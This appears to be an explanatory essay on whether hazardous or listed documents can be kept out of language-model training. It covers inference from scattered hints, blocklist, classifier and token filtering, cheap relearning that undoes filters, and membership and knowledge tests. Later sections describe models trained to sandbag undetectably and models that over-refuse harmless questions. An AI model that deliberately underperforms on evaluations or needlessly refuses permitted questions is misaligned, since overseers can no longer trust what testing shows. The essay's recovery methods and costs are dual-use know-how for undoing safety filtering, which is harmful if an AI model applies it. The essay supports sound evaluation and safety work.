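Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The figures for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that included the numbers 1 to 300 after the question, which apparently lets a model do extra computation. Without those numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning mode can't be switched off, and Greenblatt sees a small chance that it sometimes did hidden reasoning. Every model scored at or near chance on questions with four linked facts.

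A model tested on real facts may have learned the combined answer directly rather than inferring it from separate facts. To reduce this risk, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, dropped questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt instead chose facts so loosely connected that hardly anyone would have written about them together.

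Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided the problem by controlling all the training data. They extended Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies by giving each person a friend and an enemy, and trained small models from scratch on these biographies. The models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that combined two, such as the birthday of someone's friend. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on two-fact questions about them to as much as 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%.

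Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person without writing out the steps only if pretraining included combined facts about that person. They tested models of up to 774 million parameters, and their conclusion seems too strong for larger ones. The invented people in Balesni and colleagues' experiment had never appeared in such text, yet Llama 3 correctly answered a fifth of the questions about them. The programming languages in the experiment had appeared in many kinds of text, which may explain why it could. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents could provide the necessary exposure.

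The dispute matters less for hazardous knowledge than it might seem, because a user can let the model reason before it answers, or ask for the two facts separately and combine them. A developer worried about a conclusion that follows easily from two permitted facts should assume that the model can reach it.

### Why list matching and membership tests miss it

An exclusion list fails here because no single document contains what the developer is looking for. The forum post about oatcakes has a different hash from the cracker recipe, shares no long n-gram with it, and is many token edits away. Having a language model check whether each document teaches the temperature for the crackers wouldn't help either, because the correct answer for the post would be no.

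To find the oatcake post and its companion page, the developer would have to consider documents in combination. A billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which is far too many to judge. The developer could narrow the search to texts about the same baker, but only after guessing where the hints might be. In the city experiment, even a successful search would not be enough. A few accurate distances are enough to locate a city, so deleting half of the 5,000 examples would still leave plenty of evidence. (Treutlein and colleagues did not measure how few examples the models needed.)

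A membership test on the target document will also find almost nothing. Suppose an excluded paper of 8,000 tokens contains one dangerous number, written as a single token, and that inference raises the model's probability for that token from 10% to nearly 100%. The paper's average log-probability then rises by

$$\frac{\ln 10}{8000} \approx 0.0003$$

per token. Banaei and colleagues found that inserting a scientific paper once added about 0.023, roughly 80 times as much, and even that was usually too little to identify a single document. The rest of the paper's wording is no more predictable than before, because the model has learned nothing about it.

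If the model combines the facts only when asked, there may be no rise. A membership score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed text, so the model cannot write out its reasoning first. A model that has learned about the oatcakes might assign no higher probability to "190 °C" in the cracker recipe, yet give that temperature to a user who lets it reason first. The low score is correct about membership, since neither the document nor any copy of it was in the training data. A tester who asks about the crackers and allows reasoning would find the knowledge in either case.

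### From single facts to working methods

All of these experiments fall far short of recovering a hazardous method. In the city experiment, every training example contained evidence, and about a fifth of the examples concerned each city. In pretraining, the relevant hints would be scattered among trillions of tokens about other things. Treutlein and colleagues expect that this could make inference harder, but that the greater variety of the data could help. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show the ability in safety-relevant settings. That judgement shouldn't reassure anyone about current models, because the models they tested are now old and Greenblatt's results show how quickly the related ability to combine facts has improved.

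The hidden facts were also very simple, whereas a method may depend on many details. If the model had to infer ten details independently, each with the 56% success rate of the city experiment, it would get all ten right about 0.3% of the time. With a 90% success rate for each, it would get all ten right 35% of the time.

That calculation understates the risk if permitted documents already state nine of the ten details. The model then has to infer only one, and a user with some expertise could ask several times and reject implausible answers. A user without expertise would have more trouble, because inferred facts look just like mistakes. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes a similar point about discoveries, which its mathematical boundary can't fully separate from hallucinations. Inference is therefore probably most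 dangerous where an excluded document adds one missing fact to an otherwise public method. These experiments give little reason to expect that a model could reconstruct a long, unfamiliar procedure.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also provides some indirect evidence, from pretraining. It reports that removing medical text worked better as training compute grew. With the most precise filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. If larger models were inferring the missing knowledge, the filter should have become less effective. But the filter removed a whole subject, probably including most of the hints, so the result may not apply to a developer who deletes only listed documents.

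Models trained only on old text could provide a more realistic test. *Talkie*, a 13-billion-parameter model described in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including scientific journals and patents. Researchers could ask it about a discovery from the 1930s whose component facts were already in print. They would have to rule out leaks from later text, which is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) treats any correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff date as a sign of leakage. That is sensible for most historical events, which nobody could have deduced in advance, but a correct answer about a scientific result might instead come from the kind of inference the researchers want to detect.

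## Filtering by subject instead of by document

A subject filter can catch a paraphrase that shares no run of words with anything on an exclusion list. A developer that deletes every page about rye crackers also deletes the newspaper column, even if nobody at the company knew it existed. But a subject filter does not guarantee that any particular page is removed. It could catch 98% of pages about crackers and miss the baker's page, so a developer that has promised to exclude that page also needs the list.

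### A filter in two stages

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data to try to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They worked with proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are close to weapons research but fairly harmless on their own.

The first stage is a blocklist of technical terms. The researchers started from 15,231 papers containing proxy knowledge, which experts had collected for the public benchmark WMDP-Bio. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text and checked that each was relevant to biological risk. After the researchers dropped terms too common in general biology, 6,178 remained. The blocklist flagged any document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the main training data, or about 34.5 million of 410 million documents.

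The second stage is a classifier, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores each flagged document in chunks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and removes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The researchers set the threshold this low to miss little, accepting many false alarms. In the last part of training, which used a higher share of scientific text, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of them, so the two stages removed 4.96%. At a threshold of 0.5, they would have removed only 2.02%.

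Each stage makes up for a weakness in the other. Looking up words takes little enough computation to run on hundreds of millions of documents, but it can't distinguish a virology paper from a news story that mentions two viruses. A classifier can use the context, but running it on every document would take far more computation. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

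On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, depending on the test set. O'Brien and colleagues don't report these figures for the classifier. They didn't measure the errors of either stage on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

About two thirds of the hazardous test documents were paraphrases, which Llama produced by rewriting the hazardous papers as articles, lectures and exams. The 98% is therefore decent evidence that the blocklist still works when the format changes. But the instructions for articles and lectures required Llama to keep all technical terminology, which a blocklist depends on, so the test provides little evidence about paraphrases in plain words.

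### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions, and models can often pick the right option without knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second test, they left the options out of the prompt and recorded which of four answers the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

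| Filter in main training | Filter in last part | Proxy questions with options | Proxy questions without options | MMLU (general exam) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

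Without answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With options, they kept 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that may be real knowledge from ordinary biology or from documents the filter missed, and some may be skill at choosing between options. A failed experiment suggests that this skill matters. The researchers added documents full of deliberately false statements about the subject to confuse the models, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the vocabulary alone helped the models guess.

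General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the third row comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points after brief training on multiple-choice questions, so the gain is weak evidence that filtering makes a model better.

### Retraining, and answers supplied in the prompt

The 10,000 steps of further training that these models resisted used only 305 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

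Ordinary use of an open model also involves further training, often on harmless text. When the researchers trained their models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered ones regained no proxy knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method that protects a finished model by scrambling its processing of harmful text.

Filtering did not stop models from using information in the prompt. The researchers asked 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, with and without the abstract, and the filtered models did well when they had it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model resisted retraining combined with supplied abstracts. Filtering therefore protects most against people who don't have the excluded document. Someone who has it can paste it into the prompt and ask for help, and a model with a search tool might find it on its own.

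### Plain words, other languages and ordinary science

A document with fewer than two blocklisted terms never reaches the classifier, so a better classifier would not catch it. Suppose a blocklist for crackers contains "rye flour", "caraway" and "crispbread". It would flag the newspaper column, which uses the first two, but miss a letter to the editor that tells readers to rub butter into the dark flour, throw in some seeds and bake for twelve minutes. Writers for a general audience often replace technical terms, so the filter can miss documents even when nobody is trying to get around it.

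Translations are another gap. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier only on English text and found that it removed some harmless translation exercises. They suspect the foreign text caused these errors. The blocklist also came from English papers. Some of its terms, such as virus names, would probably still match in a French translation, but few would match in Chinese script. The experiment can't measure how much this matters, because its main training data was English. A developer with multilingual data would need to build and test the filter in each language.

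Useful fragments can also sit inside documents about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, gives GPT-2 as an example. OpenAI trained it on English documents, a few of which quoted a sentence or two of French, and it still learned some basic French. There would have been no good reason for a classifier that judges whole documents to remove an English article because it quoted a sentence of French.

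A model can sometimes learn from the permitted text most of what the developer wants to remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two million children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. A model trained without the stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did 65% of the way through its training. Stories about deadlines share nearly everything with other stories. A hazardous subject has more vocabulary and facts of its own, so filtering it should work better, but the laboratory methods it depends on may appear throughout ordinary scientific writing.

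### Leaks of a known size

To find out how much a model learns from text that a filter misses, researchers need to know how much the filter missed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) controlled this amount in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the subject to remove. They compared a perfect filter, which would delete every Spanish story, with filters that missed a set share, such as 1%.

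Even a few missed stories made the model noticeably better at Spanish. The researchers compared filtering with selective gradient masking, which is less affected by such errors. This method reserves a small part of the model for Spanish. Stories the developer has identified as Spanish can change only that part, which the developer deletes after training. Unidentified Spanish stories can change the whole model, but in practice they also mostly change the reserved part.

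When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unidentified, the masked model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. A model trains normally on whatever a filter misses, so to match that result, a filter could miss no more than about one Spanish token in 750. Roland and colleagues likewise report that their method, GRAM, removes a subject far better than filtering when only part of the data is labeled.

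These amounts are for a whole language and may not carry over to a hazardous document. One per cent of the Spanish was about 7 million tokens, and almost any of it would help a model learn common words and grammar. For a specific temperature or quantity, one missed retelling that gives the figure could matter more than a thousand missed pages on the same general subject. Neither experiment tested this, because both measured the model's loss on a whole category of text rather than its knowledge of individual facts.

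### Filtering tokens

Rathi and Radford tried to deal with fragments by filtering individual tokens instead of documents. They removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to keep biology. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, so it can treat "virus" as medical in one sentence and as a computing term in another. They either replaced each medical token with a blank marker or left it readable but stopped the model from learning to predict it. A developer could use this approach to blank out the recipe in the newspaper column and keep the columnist's stories about her kitchen.

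The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and both kinds of filtering had more effect on the larger ones. In the largest models, replacing tokens cut effective training compute 7,000-fold, while removing whole documents cut it only about 30-fold.

The gap between those two numbers overstates the practical difference because the measure is the model's loss on medical text, which token filtering acts on directly, especially in the version that leaves the tokens readable. Models with either kind of filtering scored close to guessing on two medical exams, but token filtering lowered scores further on one of the exams and on the medical part of MMLU. It also made free-form answers much less accurate.

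The clearest benefit of token filtering was precision, because it damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The researchers tested this in models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens.

The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped some of its labels at random, a small increase in errors made filtering significantly less effective, though further errors mattered less. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which removes nearly all of the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. Larger models can still learn much of the harmless material from what remains, but aggressive filtering made them worse at everything.

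Token filtering doesn't solve the problem of hints. Rathi and Radford trained the classifier to find tokens that are about medicine, which aren't always the tokens a model learns medicine from, and they acknowledge that the classifier could miss influential tokens. For example, a page that says the crackers and the oatcakes share an oven hints at a baking temperature without stating one that the filter could remove.

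### Related proteins as paraphrases

An October 2026 study tested subject filtering on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict missing letters much as an ordinary language model predicts words. Proteins with a common ancestor, called homologues, have similar sequences and often have similar functions. They are a rough equivalent of paraphrases, because a model can learn about one protein from its homologues.

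In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on filtered data. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the data. Their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, 4.8% of the data.

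At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only 1.6 times the effect on the model's loss for viral proteins. The two filters differ in both the range of viruses they cover and how they treat relatives, so comparing them can't show how much the relatives contributed. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the damage was mostly limited to those families. The model apparently learned little from distant relatives, which makes a narrow filter more promising for proteins than for facts that people restate in many kinds of text.

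The average also doesn't show how much the damage varied between virus families. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, one family accounted for about 77.5% of the total damage, while predictions about some others hardly changed. A filter can therefore look effective across a whole subject but have almost no effect on the part someone cares about.

A model can regain part of an excluded ability without any excluded data. The researchers took the largest model with the widest filter and trained it further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had an effect.

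Training on the removed sequences restored nearly everything. For the largest models, this took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about $47 to $79 of rented processor time. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 0.4% of the computation used to train the model in the first place:

$$\frac{24\times10^{18}}{6\times(3\times10^{9})\times(315\times10^{9})}\approx 0.004$$

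The same recovery would cost about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters, and the smallest models had already recovered when the researchers first checked. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with suitable text could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. This qualifies O'Brien and colleagues' result but doesn't contradict it, because they also expect getting the text to be the main obstacle. Most protein sequences are public, so that obstacle doesn't exist for proteins.

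Document filtering looks less durable in Rathi and Radford's results than in *Deep Ignorance*. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to regain medical knowledge after document filtering as after a standard unlearning method, compared with 13 times as many after token replacement. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as durable as the post-training methods they tried. The two teams used different subjects, filters and comparison methods, so neither ratio should be treated as a general property of filtering.

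### Whether larger models need better filters

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in medical text, in proteins, and in Roland and colleagues' models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap can widen even when the filtered models improve with size. On mutations in viral proteins, the unfiltered protein models gained 0.196 in rank correlation (a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1) between the smallest size and the largest, while the models trained without viral proteins gained 0.071. For safety, the absolute level a filtered model reaches matters more than the gap.

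Filtering may also become less effective as models get larger. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might be enough to teach them the hazardous material. Shilov and colleagues point to research on poisoned training data, in which the number of malicious documents needed to affect a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed hazardous documents work the same way, a larger training set needs a more accurate filter, because the same error rate leaves more documents behind. Poisoned documents are a special case, since somebody designs them to have an effect, but Rathi and Radford also suggest that filtering might become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. None of these measurements covers models large enough to rule that out for a frontier model.

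### The price of a wider filter

A wider filter catches more paraphrases and hints, but it also removes more harmless knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured this trade-off with models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. A narrow filter removed articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. A wide filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain a lot of biology.

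They express each loss of knowledge as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model could predict the same text equally well with 95% less training compute. A negative penalty means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Wide filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
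| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The wide filter raised the penalty on biology by one percentage point and the penalty on neighbouring subjects by 60 points. Relearning biology also took 92 million tokens instead of 85 million. For most purposes, these small effects on biology don't justify the much larger loss in neighbouring subjects. Both filters improved the model on culture and history because the researchers kept the amount of training the same and so trained it on more of those articles.

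Protein models lost much less of what the filter was meant to keep. Even the widest filter changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.006, compared with 0.161 on viral ones at 650 million parameters. The difference is probably due to how separate the subjects are. Training on viral proteins seems to help a model little with other proteins, while the wide Wikipedia filter deleted neighbouring subjects. Weapons-related biology overlaps with vaccines, infectious disease and laboratory technique, so a developer should expect side effects closer to those in the Wikipedia case.

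Broad benchmarks can miss the losses caused by removing harmless documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, MMLU scores fell by less than two points, but a sample of the documents removed after both stages of filtering included an article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. Losing millions of documents could leave gaps that four general tests would not detect, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be unpredictable.

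Filtering can also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token replacement refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions.

A developer that keeps its weights private can reduce the downside of filtering by giving approved users, such as vaccine researchers, access to the removed knowledge. Training a separate model for each group would be expensive, so GRAM trains one model with a removable module for each sensitive subject. Roland and colleagues tested it with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and produced five versions for a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. A developer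 that releases open weights can't restrict access this way, because anyone who downloads the modules can use them.

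## What a membership test and a knowledge test show together

A developer that has used an exclusion list, a subject filter or both still has to check whether they worked. An outsider can score the target document with a membership test and ask the model questions about the document's contents. In the table below, a score is high if it exceeds a threshold the tester set in advance. A model passes the knowledge test if it answers clearly better than blind guessing, which is the outcome the developer hoped to avoid.

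| Membership score | Knowledge test | Explanations that remain open | What it means for a claim of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Passed | The document was in the training data. Or near-duplicates raised the score, and they or other texts taught the content. | The content claim is probably false and the copy claim is doubtful. The file claim may be true. |
| High | Failed | The model learned the wording but can't use the content. Or the text is easy to predict. Or the model refused or underperformed. | The copy claim is doubtful. The content claim may be true, but needs a better test. |
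| Low | Passed | The model learned the content from paraphrases, translations, fragments or unrelated texts. Or it trained on the document, which left too faint a trace. Or the answers were guessable. | The content claim is probably false. The file and copy claims may be true or false. |
| Low | Failed | The document and its content were both absent. Or the model trained on the document and learned little. Or it has the content but refused, underperformed or needs brief training to recover it. | All three claims may be true, but the result proves none of them. |

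The file claim may be true in every row, because neither test involves the developer's files. Company records are better evidence for that claim. Ertan and colleagues point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US copyright case decided in 2025, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

A developer would most like to publish the result in the last row, but that result is not strong evidence, because both tests miss a lot.

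### A threshold from texts known to be absent

Cooper and colleagues set the threshold with a conformal test, a statistical method that ranks one new case among a sample of known ones. The tester collects control texts that the model can't have trained on and that resemble the candidate in source, format and length, then scores the candidate and the controls in the same way. In their experiments, the score is the probability that the model produces the rest of a passage when given its beginning. The method uses only the ranking, so a loss ratio would also work.

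With $N$ controls and a target false positive rate of $\alpha$, the tester computes

$$K = \lfloor \alpha\,(N+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The candidate must score higher than the $K$th-highest control, and a tie doesn't count. With 99 controls and a 5% false positive rate, $K = 0.05 \times 100 = 5$, so the candidate must beat the fifth-highest control.

Suppose the tester compares the rye cracker page with 99 control recipes that other bakers posted after the model's training cutoff. If the page was also absent from training and is otherwise like the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five, and so of scoring above the fifth-highest control, whatever the distribution of the scores.

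The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, the lowest possible false positive rate is 1%, and a rate of 0.1% requires 999 controls. The 5% false positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. A formula from Cooper and colleagues for independent scores implies that the true rate for one particular set of 99 would usually be between about 2% and 10%. The guarantee also applies to each document separately, so a tester who checks 200 documents that were all absent from the training data should expect to flag about ten.

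Controls are especially important for short passages, which a model can often complete without having memorized them. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that were in the training data of OLMo 2 32B and, as controls, 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next ten exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages, and the false positive rate calculated from the controls was 1.84%. About 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54) were therefore false positives, though the comparison doesn't show which ones. When the model had to produce the next 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages, and the false positive rate fell to 0.04%.

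### Where the guarantee fails

The ranking argument assumes that if the developer left the candidate out, it would score like one of the controls. This assumption fails when the training data contains near-duplicates of the candidate but not of the controls. An absent document can then rank in the top five far more than 5% of the time. Adding controls doesn't help, because 10,000 uncopied recipes only give a more precise estimate of how uncopied recipes score. Counting near-duplicates as members, as Cooper and colleagues do, solves only part of the problem, because copies outside their tolerance still raise the score.

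Controls that people have copied as often as the candidate are hard to find, because a text that has circulated for years is usually old enough for the model to have trained on it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in the training data of most models. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so there can be no new stories by him to serve as properly matched controls. They suggest using looser controls, such as other mystery stories, and stating this in the result. Even with that disclosure, the stated false positive rate applies to mystery stories in general and may be wrong for a famous one.

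Controls that were unknowingly drawn from the training data cause the opposite error by making the threshold too high. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls turned out to be members, apparently because new entries reused old text. At the strictest setting for 50-token passages, removing those twelve raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contamination in about one control in 400 could therefore make it look as though a developer had not trained on the text being tested.

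### Why a low score doesn't show absence

Cooper and colleagues' test can support a claim of memorization, but a negative result supports no claim at all. Even at a less strict setting, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, fewer than 3% of the 50-token Wikipedia passages from the training data beat the threshold, so an auditor who treated the rest as absent from the data would have been wrong about all of them.

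A membership test can miss nearly all of a book that was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, setting each threshold at the highest score of any passage in the later book. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only one passage in *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, exceeded its threshold. Overlapping passages from one book aren't independent, so this comparison has no guaranteed false positive rate.

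The detection rate of 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues measured shows how little a low score should change an auditor's mind. At a 1% false positive rate, their test gave a low score to 96.2% of documents that were present and 99% of those that were absent. An auditor who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the document was in training should lower that, after a low score, to

$$\frac{0.962}{0.962 + 0.99} \approx 49.3\%$$

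A high score on the same test would raise it to 79%, provided the document had no near-duplicates.

### Passing a knowledge test by guessing

If a model gives the right oven temperature for the crackers, the answer doesn't show whether the model learned it from the baker's page, the newspaper column or a different baker. The answer may not even show that the model has the knowledge, especially when the test is multiple-choice.

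O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP-Bio benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models given only the answer options, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers' own unfiltered model scored 73% on the questions that all three guessed correctly and 43% on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on the full benchmark, 65% without the guessable questions, and 46% on a version in which it rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. A developer could therefore make the same model look much more or less knowledgeable by choosing a different version of the test.

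The problem also occurs outside biology and in tests that use images. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model scored 51% on MMMU Pro, an image-based test with ten options per question, without being shown the question or the image.

Removing every question that models can answer from the options alone may also remove some that measure knowledge, because a knowledgeable model can sometimes infer the question from the options and then answer it properly. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this from a shortcut. Models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question, and another model checks whether the guess means the same as the real question. A correct answer with a wrong guess suggests a shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues had no such check, so some of the 405 questions they removed may have measured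 real knowledge.

Answers to open questions are much harder to guess because there are no options to choose from. The tester can have another model compare each reply with a reference answer. But open questions give the tested model more opportunity to refuse.

### Failing a knowledge test without being ignorant

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compared open and multiple-choice questions on the full WMDP benchmark, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the open questions, and Qwen3 8B refused about 1%. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and they answered the questions they had refused in open form about as accurately as the ones they had never refused. Counting refusals as wrong answers would therefore have underestimated what the models knew.

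Refusal rates differ widely between models, so the size of this error does too. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on biology prompts and found a gap of 90 percentage points between the best and worst in how often they refused prompts they should refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 96.4%, but scored only 76.3% on prompts it should have answered. A tester who asked such a model harmless questions about an excluded paper might get many refusals, which would not show what the model knows.

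A refusal also doesn't show that the model has the answer. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the models it compared, but hardly distinguished between more and less dangerous prompts. The best solution is to test a version of the model without refusal training, which requires the developer's cooperation unless the weights are public.

A model might also answer badly without openly refusing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors couldn't reliably identify models trained to underperform. Training these models on one correct example restored their full performance, but such training sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform.

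Unfamiliarity with a test's format can also lower a score, but testers can check for this. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model and the unfiltered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their blocklist flagged. Both models' scores on the biology questions rose by about two points. If the filtered model had done badly only because it was unfamiliar with the format, its score should have risen more.

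### Knowledge that returns after brief training

Some models fail a knowledge test because the developer suppressed the content after pretraining. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with several common unlearning methods quickly recovered the removed content when retrained on it. The training text doesn't have to contain the missing answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that examples in the same format about different people could restore those answers, while texts about the same people in a different format did not.

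This makes a failed test on an unlearned model weak evidence for a content claim, particularly if the developer plans to release the weights. A relearning test can help if it compares the unlearned model with the right one. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies simpler models that store facts as links between entries. It compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the facts, and gives both the same further training.

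The test needs access to the weights, or at least permission to train the model, but not much computing power. The longest runs by O'Brien and colleagues, with 10,000 steps, took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Producing the retrained reference takes much more computing power.

### Training without the related texts

The most direct way to separate membership from knowledge is to train models on different versions of the data. A developer could train one model on everything, a second without the target document, and a third without the document or any related texts, including its reposts, paraphrases and translations.

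In a made-up example, the full model answers 80 of 100 questions about the cracker recipe correctly, the model trained without the baker's page answers 78, and the model trained without the whole cluster answers 45. Deleting the page alone removes two correct answers, and deleting the rest of the cluster removes 33 more. The remaining 45 must come from other texts or from guessing. A list that excluded only the baker's page would be accurate but would remove very little of the model's knowledge of the recipe.

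The two lost answers don't measure how much a model can learn from the page alone. A model trained on the page but none of the related documents might do nearly as well as the full model, because the page and the column contain mostly the same facts. To find out, the developer would have to train that model too.

This comparison requires the training data, a reliable way to find the whole cluster, and enough computing power for several training runs. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, each of which took about five days on 128 H100 processors, and a $476,000 contract covered all the project's pretraining. They removed a whole subject, so they did not have to decide which texts belonged to a cluster. No outsider could repeat this for a frontier model. A developer would probably use smaller models as stand-ins, and those might learn less from a rare document than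 the frontier model does.

### Questions about details in only one document

Outsiders can try a comparison that takes far fewer resources. They need only the target document and the ability to ask the model questions. The tester writes some questions about facts that many sources share and others about details that appear only in the document. For the cracker page, the tester might ask why rye dough crumbles, which many sources explain, and then ask for details found only on that page, such as the name of the aunt who taught the baker the recipe and what she used as a rolling pin.

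A model that does well on the shared facts but knows none of the page's unique details probably learned about rye crackers elsewhere. If it also knows the aunt's name, it probably trained on the page or on a copy that kept the story, since the newspaper column left the story out.

The tester has to estimate how often a model would guess these details correctly. One way is to put the same questions to models whose training ended before the baker posted the page. If those models are right 5% of the time and the questions are independent, the chance of guessing at least three out of ten correctly is about 1%. The tester also needs to search the web for the details, since they would not be unique to the page if the baker had also mentioned them in an interview, for example.

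A model's failure on questions about details found only in one document is weak evidence that the document was absent from its training data, because a model trained on a page once may not retain such details. In hazardous documents, these unique details may also be the least important. A model could fail every question about a paper's acknowledgements or sample labels and still describe the paper's method correctly, because it learned the method from five other papers. The tester should therefore report results separately for questions about unique details and questions about information shared with other documents, and use the shared ones to judge danger.

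Existing tests are poorly suited to tracing a model's knowledge to a particular document. According to O'Brien and colleagues, there is no public record of which paper each WMDP-Bio question came from. They also based questions on biology abstracts, but an expert should be able to answer these without reading the paper. That is sensible for measuring knowledge of a subject, but it means a correct answer doesn't show that the model was trained on that paper.

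### Searching by meaning

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for texts that contain the document's information in any wording. This search shows whether the model could have learned the information from that data, but not whether it did.

How much an auditor finds depends heavily on how many candidate texts they check. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates of programming problems in CodeForces, the closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems. Checking 100 texts in each dataset raised the share to 76%. A developer who checked only the closest text would have missed most of the affected problems.

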